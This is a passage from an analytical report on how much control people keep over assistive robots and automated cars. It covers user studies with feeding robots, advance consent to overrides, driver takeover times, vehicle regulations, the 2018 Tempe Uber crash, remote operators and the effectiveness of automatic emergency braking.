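A robot can also act for someone else, such as the company that programmed it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same household robot. One followed the manufacturer's program, one learned chores from the user's demonstrations, one was steered from a distance by a hired professional, and one was steered by the user. After reading each description, participants answered six questions about agency on a scale from 1 to 5.

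The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the ratings. A robot that acted by itself scored 0.87 points lower than one the user steered. Involving a third party, either the manufacturer or the hired operator, lowered the rating by 2.00 points. When both applied, the estimated drop was 0.98 points smaller than the sum of the two.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|
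| The user steers it | 3.37 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, and it acts alone | 3.37 − 0.87 | 2.5 |
| A hired operator steers it | 3.37 − 2.00 | 1.4 |
| It runs on the manufacturer's program | 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 | 1.5 |

The 0.98 is an interaction term, included because the two losses together are smaller than their sum. Without it, the model would predict a rating of 0.5 for the manufacturer's robot, which is below the bottom of the scale. Autonomous action makes a clear difference to the user only when the user would otherwise be in control, and it hardly matters whether somebody else steers the robot or has programmed it to steer itself.

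The robot the user had taught did fairly well because it carried out the user's own instructions. But its description also said that a dissatisfied user could take over with a controller, while the manufacturer's robot could start chores nobody had asked for. Participants may have been responding to these differences as much as to the programming. The user-taught robot's predicted rating of 2.5 is also below the middle of the scale, so Yang and colleagues' phrase "highly preserved" is too strong.

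For somebody who trusted the hired operator, the predicted rating rose from 1.4 to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the user had taught. The operator is also a worker with their own stake in how the robot is run.

Participants' preferences depended on the risk. They were happy to let a robot water the plants or fetch the post by itself. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last. These are the tasks where a mistake does the most harm, and where advocates of machine intervention would most like software to check the person. Some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer because they doubted they could control it well.

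All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 of them were women, and nearly all had some college education. They were judging descriptions of robots they had never used, and might object more or less after a month with one at home. The study is therefore better evidence about which questions to ask than about what disabled people want.

### What disabled users preferred

Results from non-disabled volunteers may not apply to disabled users, and Collier and colleagues say their own do not carry over directly. In a pilot study, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people differed in how they operated a robot arm and in how difficult they found the tasks.

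*How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Florida, one of the few studies to follow disabled users for more than a day. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. In the automatic group, people clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. In the manual group, they directed each movement of the gripper. According to the *Clinical Activities* page of UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab, the automatic group needed far fewer clicks. With practice, the manual group became about as fast at fetching objects from counter height, though not from near the floor.

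The manual group was nevertheless more satisfied, according to slides from UCF (2009). The scores covered competence, adaptability and self-esteem, so they are closer to dignity than the word "satisfaction" suggests. Supporters of user control tend to cite this result, but it is fragile because the study compared two very small groups of different people. According to the slides, the automatic mode was also not as fast or convenient as its users had expected, so they may have been disappointed with the robot rather than unhappy about losing control.

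In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a robot arm feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the least automated version, the user chose how the fork should pick up the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle. Other versions automated one of these decisions, sometimes with a deliberate error. They found no significant differences between the levels of automation and no clear preference for more automation, but with ten people, this is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter.

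The participants' comments are more informative. One wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another liked automation but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure. A third, who had used an arm without any automation, estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit would take 45 minutes. The robot took about a minute and a half. Nobody in the study tried steering the whole movement by hand, and few people would want to if each bite took 45 minutes. On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time.

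The six people with the most limited movement gave higher ratings than the other four on questions about control and effort, and found the robot more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think those who could do more for themselves expected more of the robot. If so, no single default can suit everyone who needs help with eating.

*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at a rehabilitation trade fair in which 24 wheelchair users tried a robot arm that suggested movements for them to carry out. Afterwards, they rated how much automation they would like on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. People often pick the middle of a scale, and these participants had just used a system somewhere near the middle. But they also said they avoided full automation because they did not want to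 depend on technical devices.

Users can also tune the help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them, and all 17 settled on a setting. Collier and colleagues point out that users did not choose the setting that gave the best performance, even though they had tried it. Users may have valued something the researchers weren't measuring, or may not have used the better setting long enough to appreciate it.

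### Changing the terms during a meal

Nanavati and colleagues tested a feeding robot that lets people change its level of autonomy during real meals. The robot finds food on a plate, picks it up with a fork and brings it to the user's mouth. A web page lets the user pause it, send it back or choose another action. The user can also steer it directly.

Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with the robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A bite typically took between one minute and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The participants still rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Their ratings of its usability ranged from A+ to F, with the F coming from a man who could already feed himself with another technique.

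One of the six, Jonathan Ko, then used the robot at home for five days and ten meals. In some lighting the robot could not reliably find his face, and he did not want it coming near his eyes. He steered it to his mouth himself, which took many small, tiring movements. He then worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he needed only one button. At other times he let the robot move above the food, paused it and steered it the rest of the way himself. The researchers had not anticipated these solutions. In five of the ten meals, the robot working by itself picked up at least 80 per cent of the bites it attempted.

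Ko didn't want control over everything. When the researchers showed him how the software represented obstacles around his chair, he told them to automate it completely. He also hoped to eat while working, but the robot took too much of his attention. He expected his caregivers would prefer to feed him themselves on busy days, and he thought that was reasonable.

These meals are the best evidence for letting users set the terms, because Ko used his control to keep the robot from failing. He might want less control over a robot that rarely failed, however. Ko was also a co-author of the paper, and researchers attended every meal to set up the robot and monitor its software.

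### Seizures, dementia and danger to other people

Suppose a user has a seizure while the arm is holding a fork near their face, and their hand pushes the joystick forward. As with a muscle spasm, the arm can ignore the joystick without overruling the user. Because the seizure detection may be wrong, the arm should do as little as possible, such as moving the fork away and calling for help, and should not continue the meal. It also needs a rule for returning control, because people are often confused for a while after a seizure. The user can choose this rule beforehand, for example by requiring a carer to confirm that the user has recovered.

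Dementia is a harder case, because the person does give directions but may not understand their consequences. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person with dementia for their safety. But understanding varies from one decision to another, so a diagnosis alone should not take away a person's control over everything the robot does. Someone who has forgotten whether they took their pills may still know that they want tea. A robot could follow their wishes about the tea and ask a nurse about the pills.

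Research on users gives little guidance on how to share control with people who don't understand the robot. The Florida trial required a minimum score on a test of cognition, and the Barcelona hospital excluded patients with dementia or delirium from its experiment.

Danger to a third person limits the view more sharply. A user's authority over their own life does not extend to other people's bodies. If a wheelchair user drives towards a child, automatic braking protects the child, so it is not paternalistic towards the user. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study wanted to prepare the allergic child's snack themselves, but the child would bear the risk, so their preference cannot settle how the task should be done.

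Other people's safety can also become a pretext for restricting the user. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might stop an arm from carrying hot drinks whenever a visitor is in the room, although nobody would forbid a non-disabled host to pour tea. The limits on the user should be no stricter than those on other people who create a similar risk, and stopping the dangerous movement is usually enough.

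### Agreeing in advance to an override

Users could deal with some of these cases by authorising overrides before they need them. One user might tell the arm to put down whatever it is holding if they have a seizure, and another might tell a wheelchair to brake at any staircase. Such an override can prevent harm without imposing someone else's judgement, because the machine follows instructions that the user gave when they could think clearly.

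Nanavati and colleagues' robot has a modest version of this. It normally waits for the user's approval between steps, but a setting called auto-continue lets it move on to the mouth as soon as its camera detects a face at the expected distance. One standing permission replaces dozens of separate ones. The user can still pause the robot, so the permission lets it act without asking again but doesn't let it override an objection.

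Agreeing in advance to be overruled is a bigger step. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. A person with diabetes, for instance, may know that low blood sugar makes them insist they are fine. They could tell a robot to bring juice and call a relative when their blood sugar is low, even if they order it to stop.

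Whether the user can withdraw this consent during an emergency depends on their condition at the time. If they can't communicate, the earlier instruction stands, since nothing has replaced it. If they are thinking clearly and say stop, the robot should obey. The earlier consent had force only because the decision was theirs, and it still is. The difficult case is a person who says stop while in the state they warned about. Letting any objection cancel the agreement would make it useless when they need it, but ignoring every objection would give the machine final authority over somebody who may have good reason to change their mind.

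Whether a robot should ignore a stop command because the user is confused depends partly on how well it recognises confusion. Suppose that one stop command in 50 comes during an episode of confusion, and that the robot detects 90 per cent of these episodes but also wrongly detects confusion in 2 per cent of other cases. Out of 1,000 stop commands, 20 come during episodes, and the robot rightly ignores 18 of them. It also ignores about 20 of the 980 commands that users give when they are not confused, so more than half of the commands it ignores are ones it should have obeyed.

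I think this is a good reason to make most advance consent easy to withdraw. A stop command should at least send the robot to its fallback state, which for an arm near someone's mouth means moving away before it stops. For the few overrides that need to continue despite an objection, the user could choose a more demanding way to cancel, such as holding a button for several seconds or confirming with a person they trust. That works like soft protection, because a determined user can still cancel the override. Someone too weak to hold the button couldn't cancel that way, so the method has to suit the user's body as well as the emergency.

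The user must also have a real choice about the terms. If a care home supplies robots only to residents who accept every override, the care home has set the terms, even if the residents sign the agreement. Agreements should name the situations they cover and expire after a fixed period, and users should be able to try out an override before relying on it. Ordinary advance consent cannot cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, or give permission on behalf of a third person.

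### What would settle the dispute about performance

Supporters of automation can argue that people will stop missing control once robots work well enough, much as few drivers miss changing gear by hand. Opponents can reply that this comparison doesn't hold for eating. The existing studies cannot show which side is right, because most lasted a single session, involved non-disabled volunteers or used robots that failed often.

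Long trials with disabled users in their own homes would test this view. Each person could live with a robot for several months, spending some weeks with high automation and some with low, in random order, and then be free to change the setting themselves. Researchers should vary the starting position to avoid the problem with Collier and colleagues' dial. They should also stay away from most meals, since Nanavati and colleagues found that their presence affected how Ko used the robot. People with cognitive impairments should be able to take part with suitable support.

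Better performance would have made up for the lost control if users kept choosing high automation after the novelty had worn off and felt no less in charge of their lives. It would not have done so if they chose less automation even though high automation saved them time, or if they stopped using the robot. Even if the average preference were clear, a minority would want something else, which is a reason to keep the level of automation adjustable. No trial could show that a robot may ignore a competent user who tells it to stop, because the objection from dignity does not depend on how well the robot performs.

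## Can a person take control back in time?

The power to take control at any moment is of little use to someone who needs five seconds to do so but has only two. Users who set their own terms will often want that power, and the view that a human should always have the final say depends on people being able to use it in time. Most of the evidence comes from cars, because researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking the wheel back from software. These findings apply only partly to robots that can wait for a person, but the person has to go through much the same steps.

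### What a takeover involves

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads, and it makes a takeover request because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand what is wrong, decide whether to brake or change lanes, move their hands and feet to the controls, act, and then steady the car on its new course. These stages can overlap or happen in the wrong order, as when a startled driver grabs the wheel before understanding the problem.

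Researchers usually measure only part of the time a person needs to take back control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies. They counted takeover time from the request, or from the event itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Many experiments stopped timing once the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 per cent. At that point the driver may not yet understand the situation and still has to steady the car.

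The time until someone first touches the controls is therefore a poor measure of whether they are ready to drive. A driver who swerves after one second scores better than one who checks the mirrors and changes lanes smoothly after three. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally busy responded fast but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. Timing a robot arm user's first touch of the joystick would have the same flaw, because the user may push it the wrong way before seeing what the gripper is holding.

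How smoothly a person takes over also depends on how the machine gives up control. *Towards smooth and safe trading of control from machine to human* (Itoh, 2015) describes an experiment in which sudden fog meant a car could not go on driving itself. The automation either shut down at once, kept steering from its map until the driver took over, or kept steering and also slowed the car. On a bend with a radius of 800 metres, the typical peak sideways acceleration during the handover was 2.0 m/s² after an immediate shutdown, 1.6 m/s² when the car kept steering, and 1.3 m/s² when it also slowed. On a straight road, the three figures were almost the same. A robot arm that holds its position until the user has a grip on the joystick should likewise be easier to take over than one that goes limp.

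### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people running industrial processes, described the "ironies of automation." Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator has to handle the hardest moments. The machine does the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice. The operator also has to watch a system that nearly always works, which is exhausting and which people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation, even though they do less.

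Professionals also have trouble taking over from automation. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls overcorrected at times, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the ocean. The crew had far more training than a typical car driver, but little practice flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable instruments.

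The ironies apply less to a robot whose user steers it often. Jonathan Ko got plenty of practice because he steered his feeding robot himself during many of his meals, while someone who supervises warehouse robots that need help twice a month gets little. Regular practice sessions would help, though they would use up some of the time that the automation saves. They would have to include faults, because ordinary steering does little to prepare anyone for a failed sensor.

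### How long drivers take

The average takeover time across the 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants, was 2.72 seconds. Averages under particular conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they probably took their time because they could. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

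| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |
| An audible request, rather than only a visual one | −1.41 s |

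The figures for traffic and for audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which such effects multiply. In an urgent situation with an audible request, a driver who is looking at a mounted screen takes back control in 2.15 seconds on average. Holding the device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20, so both together raise it to about 3.25 seconds.

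Drivers take longer to take control when they have more time to respond. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. They probably spent the extra time checking mirrors and getting into position, and Liang (2025) cites the finding that takeovers are slower but better when drivers have more time. A designer could therefore shorten takeover times by giving drivers less warning, but the takeovers would probably be worse.

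More recent analyses agree only in part. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7 per cent and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, by 14.8 per cent. The effect of alerts is about three times as large as the 0.58 seconds in the older analysis would suggest. Heavier traffic also shortened takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it lengthened them. Traffic may keep drivers alert but also give them more to check, so the result may depend on the scenarios tested. Robot designers can rely on the advice to use sound or vibration and to keep people's hands free, but not on saving a particular number of seconds.

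### The slowest drivers

Three seconds' notice may not be enough even if takeover times average 2.72 seconds, because some drivers can take much longer. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and followed the lopsided curve (a log-normal distribution) that is common for reaction times, about one driver in 50 would need more than seven seconds and about one in 370 would need more than ten. These figures are only an illustration, but Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

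The averages exclude drivers who never responded. If one driver in 100 never responded, that group would outnumber the drivers who responded after ten seconds by nearly four to one. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot show how much notice is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The quality of the simulator made no significant difference to average times, but no simulator can put a driver in real danger, and drivers who feel safe may respond more slowly than they would on a road. But people in an experiment also expect something to happen, and 92 of the studies gave them practice by testing the same people under more than one condition. Someone who has used an automated car for months without incident has neither that expectation nor that recent practice. Simulators are therefore a better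 guide to what slows people down than to how long a takeover takes in ordinary use.

Itoh concludes from this uncertainty that researchers can find a minimum time, below which nobody can respond, but not a time that is enough for everyone. Such a time is unnecessary if the car can slow down or stop when the driver does not respond.

### When the driver does not respond

In 2019, Inagaki and Sheridan made a related criticism of "conditional driving automation", the third of five levels in a widely used scale from the engineering society SAE. At this level, the car does all the driving within certain limits, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. SAE's 2016 definition assumed that the driver would be ready and that the automation would switch off a suitable time after the request. It did not settle what should happen if the driver failed to respond, even though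 nobody would then be driving.

They compared several kinds of takeover request by their expected value. Let *a* be the benefit if the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit if the car reaches a fallback state by itself, and *c* the harm if nobody is in control. For illustration, suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 100. Suppose also that, with reasonable notice, 95 per cent of drivers take over, 2 per cent would press a button to decline if they had one, and 3 per cent would do nothing.

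| What the car does after the request | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off after a set time, whatever happens | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Lets the driver decline, but otherwise switches off | 0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 − 0.03 × 100 | 6.6 |
| Keeps driving until the driver takes over, and otherwise goes to its fallback state | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 | 9.8 |

The ranking does not depend on these numbers. Continuing to drive is better than switching off by (*b* + *c*) times the chance that the driver does not respond. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the definition should require the car to keep driving, since otherwise it would not make sense to build conditional automation.

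They also considered a car that slows down as it makes the request. This gives drivers more time and should reduce panic, so more of them would take over. But if the car keeps driving itself until the driver takes over, slowing helps only when *a* is greater than *b*. If the software would handle the emergency better than the driver, encouraging the driver to take over makes things worse. Similarly, a robot arm that can lower a cup safely by itself makes things worse if it first calls for help from a user whose hand is shaking.

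### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorways, and comes close to the design Inagaki and Sheridan prefer. After a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", the car must keep driving and must switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop. It normally starts this manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request began. The driver can override the system at any time.

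Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. An earlier review they cite judged ten seconds adequate, while another found less than seven insufficient for a fully distracted driver. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so its sensors or map must show the problem about that far ahead.

A person sometimes cannot take control in time, for example when a load falls off a lorry just ahead. A draft Indian standard for the same kind of system, from ARAI, India's automotive research association, treats a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself. At 130 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about seven seconds and 130 metres, so many drivers would still be working out what was wrong when the definition applied. In less urgent cases, the rules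 give people time to take over.

Under the UN rule on driver assistance systems, by contrast, the driver is expected to be in control at all times. Responsibility for control never passes to the car, so there is formally no handover to prepare for. The car may still do most of the steering while the driver watches, which is the kind of work Bainbridge warned about.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The text, draft Regulation 185, still has to pass through a six-month objection period under the governing treaty, which began after the UN (2026) received it on 28 July. A safety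 case would suit robots better than a fixed number of seconds' notice, because a floor-cleaning robot and a drone need very different amounts. If a safety case relied on a person taking over, the manufacturer would need evidence that people do so in time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

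| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
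| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the company relied on the operator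 to recognise any real emergency.

The alert came far too late for anyone to respond. Even the shortest average response time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds, more than three times the notice the operator had. An alert at the start of the emergency would hardly have helped. The car was then travelling at 43 mph about 22 metres from the pedestrian. At the braking rate police calculated for that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to brake at full force within a tenth of a second. Earlier braking by the software could still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent a crash.

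The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her, which left roughly four seconds before full braking had to begin. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

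It also blamed Uber for making such a failure likely. Test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and people tend to pay less attention after long periods without incident. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, monitored operators' attention as they drove and let the Volvo system brake.

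The crash is evidence against making one person's attention the main safeguard, but not against letting people override machines. The operator could have overridden the car at any time. A robot cell would have the same weakness if one supervisor watched an arm all day and the software didn't report when its detections were uncertain. The arm could at least slow down whenever that happened, usually with less risk than a car has of being hit from behind.

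### Remote operators

Companies that run robotaxis and delivery robots often use remote operators. An operator may advise the machine, for instance by telling it which side of a broken-down lorry to pass, or may drive it by teleoperation. When the operator only advises, the machine's software still controls steering and braking. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use such operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it should pull off the road by itself.

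Delay matters much more when a remote operator is driving than when they are giving advice. An operator who drives sees the scene slightly late, takes time to react, and then waits for the command to reach the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves about 6 metres at 45 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. A robot arm's gripper moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 7.5 centimetres in the same time, which is a long way when it is near someone's face.

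The companies reported average one-way delays between 80 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its operators in the Philippines. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return, so if an operator were driving remotely, the delays would add nearly 0.4 seconds to their reaction time. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds one way. The US has no federal standard for acceptable delay.

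Tesla's letter to the senator describes a system that lets a remote operator take over as a last resort, when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is a sensible way to move a stranded car, but it would not have helped in Tempe. Waymo's advisers would not have helped either, because their role is not to prevent collisions.

Remote operators also perceive less than someone on the spot. They see what the cameras show, often without depth, and cannot feel a wheel slipping or a gripper pressing against a table. An operator who has just connected has to work out where the robot is, what it was doing and why it stopped. Of the steps described for drivers, noticing may take an instant because the request appears on a screen, but looking and understanding take longer.

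Advice can be dangerous too. All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case in which a Waymo car asked for help near a school bus, relied on incorrect information from a remote operator, and illegally passed the bus while its stop sign was out. The software still controlled the steering and brakes, but the operator's mistake determined what the car did. Distinguishing advising from driving helps in deciding how much delay is tolerable, but an adviser can still have considerable power over the car.

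### How many machines one person can help

Waymo has about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one operator for every 43 cars, more than one person could watch at once. Waymo instead has its operators respond when a car sends a request. An available operator answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Waymo says its cars resolve most questions themselves before the answer arrives.

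Whether 70 operators are enough depends mainly on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 operators would be busy, so cars would seldom have to wait. Now suppose a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights, 300 cars request help at once, and each request takes two minutes. Seventy operators could help only 70 cars at a time, so the last cars would wait about eight minutes. The average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many operators a fleet needs.

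A delivery robot that waits eight minutes for an operator may only annoy its customer, unless it is blocking a pavement that a wheelchair user needs. A drone with a failing battery cannot wait that long. The more a machine depends on a prompt answer, the fewer machines each operator can safely support, so a company that wants to employ fewer operators has to build machines that can manage without one for longer.

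### What to measure on robots

Researchers could settle much of this by timing takeovers on real robots in ordinary use. They should measure the time until the person has the robot moving steadily and correctly, and include in the results everyone who takes over badly or not at all. The requests should come without warning after weeks of normal operation. For assistive arms, researchers should test the people who use them, with their own switches, joysticks or eye trackers, because a driver's takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide for someone who needs several seconds to select a command. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 68 centimetres in 2.72 seconds, which may be more than the distance from the plate to the user's mouth.

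Measuring how often rare failures occur requires large trials. If researchers recorded 3,000 independent takeovers without a failure, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. A trial with 20 people would be far too small to show this. Companies with large fleets could collect this evidence fairly quickly if they logged every request, including how long it went unanswered, what the operator did and what happened next. The same records would help to estimate the chance that an override succeeds, which Flip-Team relies on.

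The most useful study would compare robots that call a person in an emergency with similar robots that go straight to their fallback state. Researchers should test this in simulation or with dummies before exposing anyone to the risk. If calling a person prevented more injuries, even counting the cases where the person responded late or not at all, that would support relying on human takeover in those situations. If the fallback did as well or better, the robot should use it first and call the person afterwards. The user could still stop the robot or take over at any time, but nobody's safety would depend on how quickly they did so.

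## When machines take control, how often are they right?

People often cannot take over in time, which strengthens the case for machines that act by themselves. But the case also depends on how often those machines act when they should. If real danger is rare, even software that rarely misjudges a situation can make more wrong interventions than right ones, as the worked example of automatic braking showed. Only records of actual use can show whether that happens, and the longest records come from cars and aircraft.

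### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking acts when a car's sensors detect an imminent crash. According to the US Department of Transportation, the car brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is not braking enough. In many models the driver can cancel the intervention by steering away or pressing hard on the accelerator, so it is a soft protection.

MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) is among the largest studies of how well such systems work. MITRE, a non-profit research company, runs a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states, which included 7.7 million of those vehicles. Cars fitted with automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which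 they ran into the vehicle ahead, with a reduction of 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. A later MITRE analysis found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

The researchers relied on crash reports alone, so they needed a way to allow for some cars being driven more than others. They used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a stand-in for time spent in traffic, on the assumption that a car's own automatic braking does not affect how often this happens. Let *S* be the number of crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, and *R* the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Then

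effectiveness = 1 − (*S* / *R* for cars with automatic braking) ÷ (*S* / *R* for cars without it).

They also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences between the groups.

The assumption about *R* matters here, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Suppose that cars without automatic braking have 1,000 crashes of each kind:

| Cars compared | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Estimated effectiveness |
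|---|---|---|---|
| Without automatic braking | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| With it, if it causes no crashes | 510 | 1,000 | 49% |
| With it, if it causes 50 crashes from behind | 535 | 1,050 | 49% |

If the braking causes no crashes, it prevents 490. If it causes 50, it prevents 465, for a net saving of 415. The formula gives 49 per cent either way, so it cannot detect harm from wrong braking, and any such harm makes the system look slightly better than it is. This harm is unlikely to overturn the result, though, because automatic braking in this example would have to cause about 325 extra crashes from behind to cancel out its benefit. That would be a rise of almost a third, which insurers would probably have noticed.

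MITRE counted a car as equipped if it left the factory with automatic braking, whether or not the braking was on at the time of the crash. This probably makes the estimate too low for drivers who leave it on. All of these cars also had a collision warning, so the 49 per cent is the combined effect of warning and braking. The study therefore cannot show how many crashes a warning alone would have prevented, which would matter to someone who objects to machine intervention.

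Results for other dangers are much weaker. Cars that could brake for pedestrians had only 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. Systems that steer a car back into its lane slightly reduced the number of cars running off the road, by an amount that varied with the speed limit. A car's success in braking for the car ahead is therefore not good evidence that it will steer well, and it is even weaker evidence that a robot arm will recognise a hand.

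### False braking and the US rule

Drivers call braking for something that is not there "phantom braking". Automotive Fleet describes complaints about some Honda and Mazda models, and an NHTSA inquiry covering about 400,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA opened the inquiry in 2022 after 354 complaints, fewer than one per thousand cars. That number is hard to interpret because most drivers who experience a false stop probably never report it, and some who do report one may not have noticed a real hazard that the car braked for.

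In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic braking on new light vehicles from September 2029. It sets demanding tests, including braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph. Litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The carmakers' trade association had argued that the required systems would cause more rear-end collisions.

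On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is final. NHTSA cites early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

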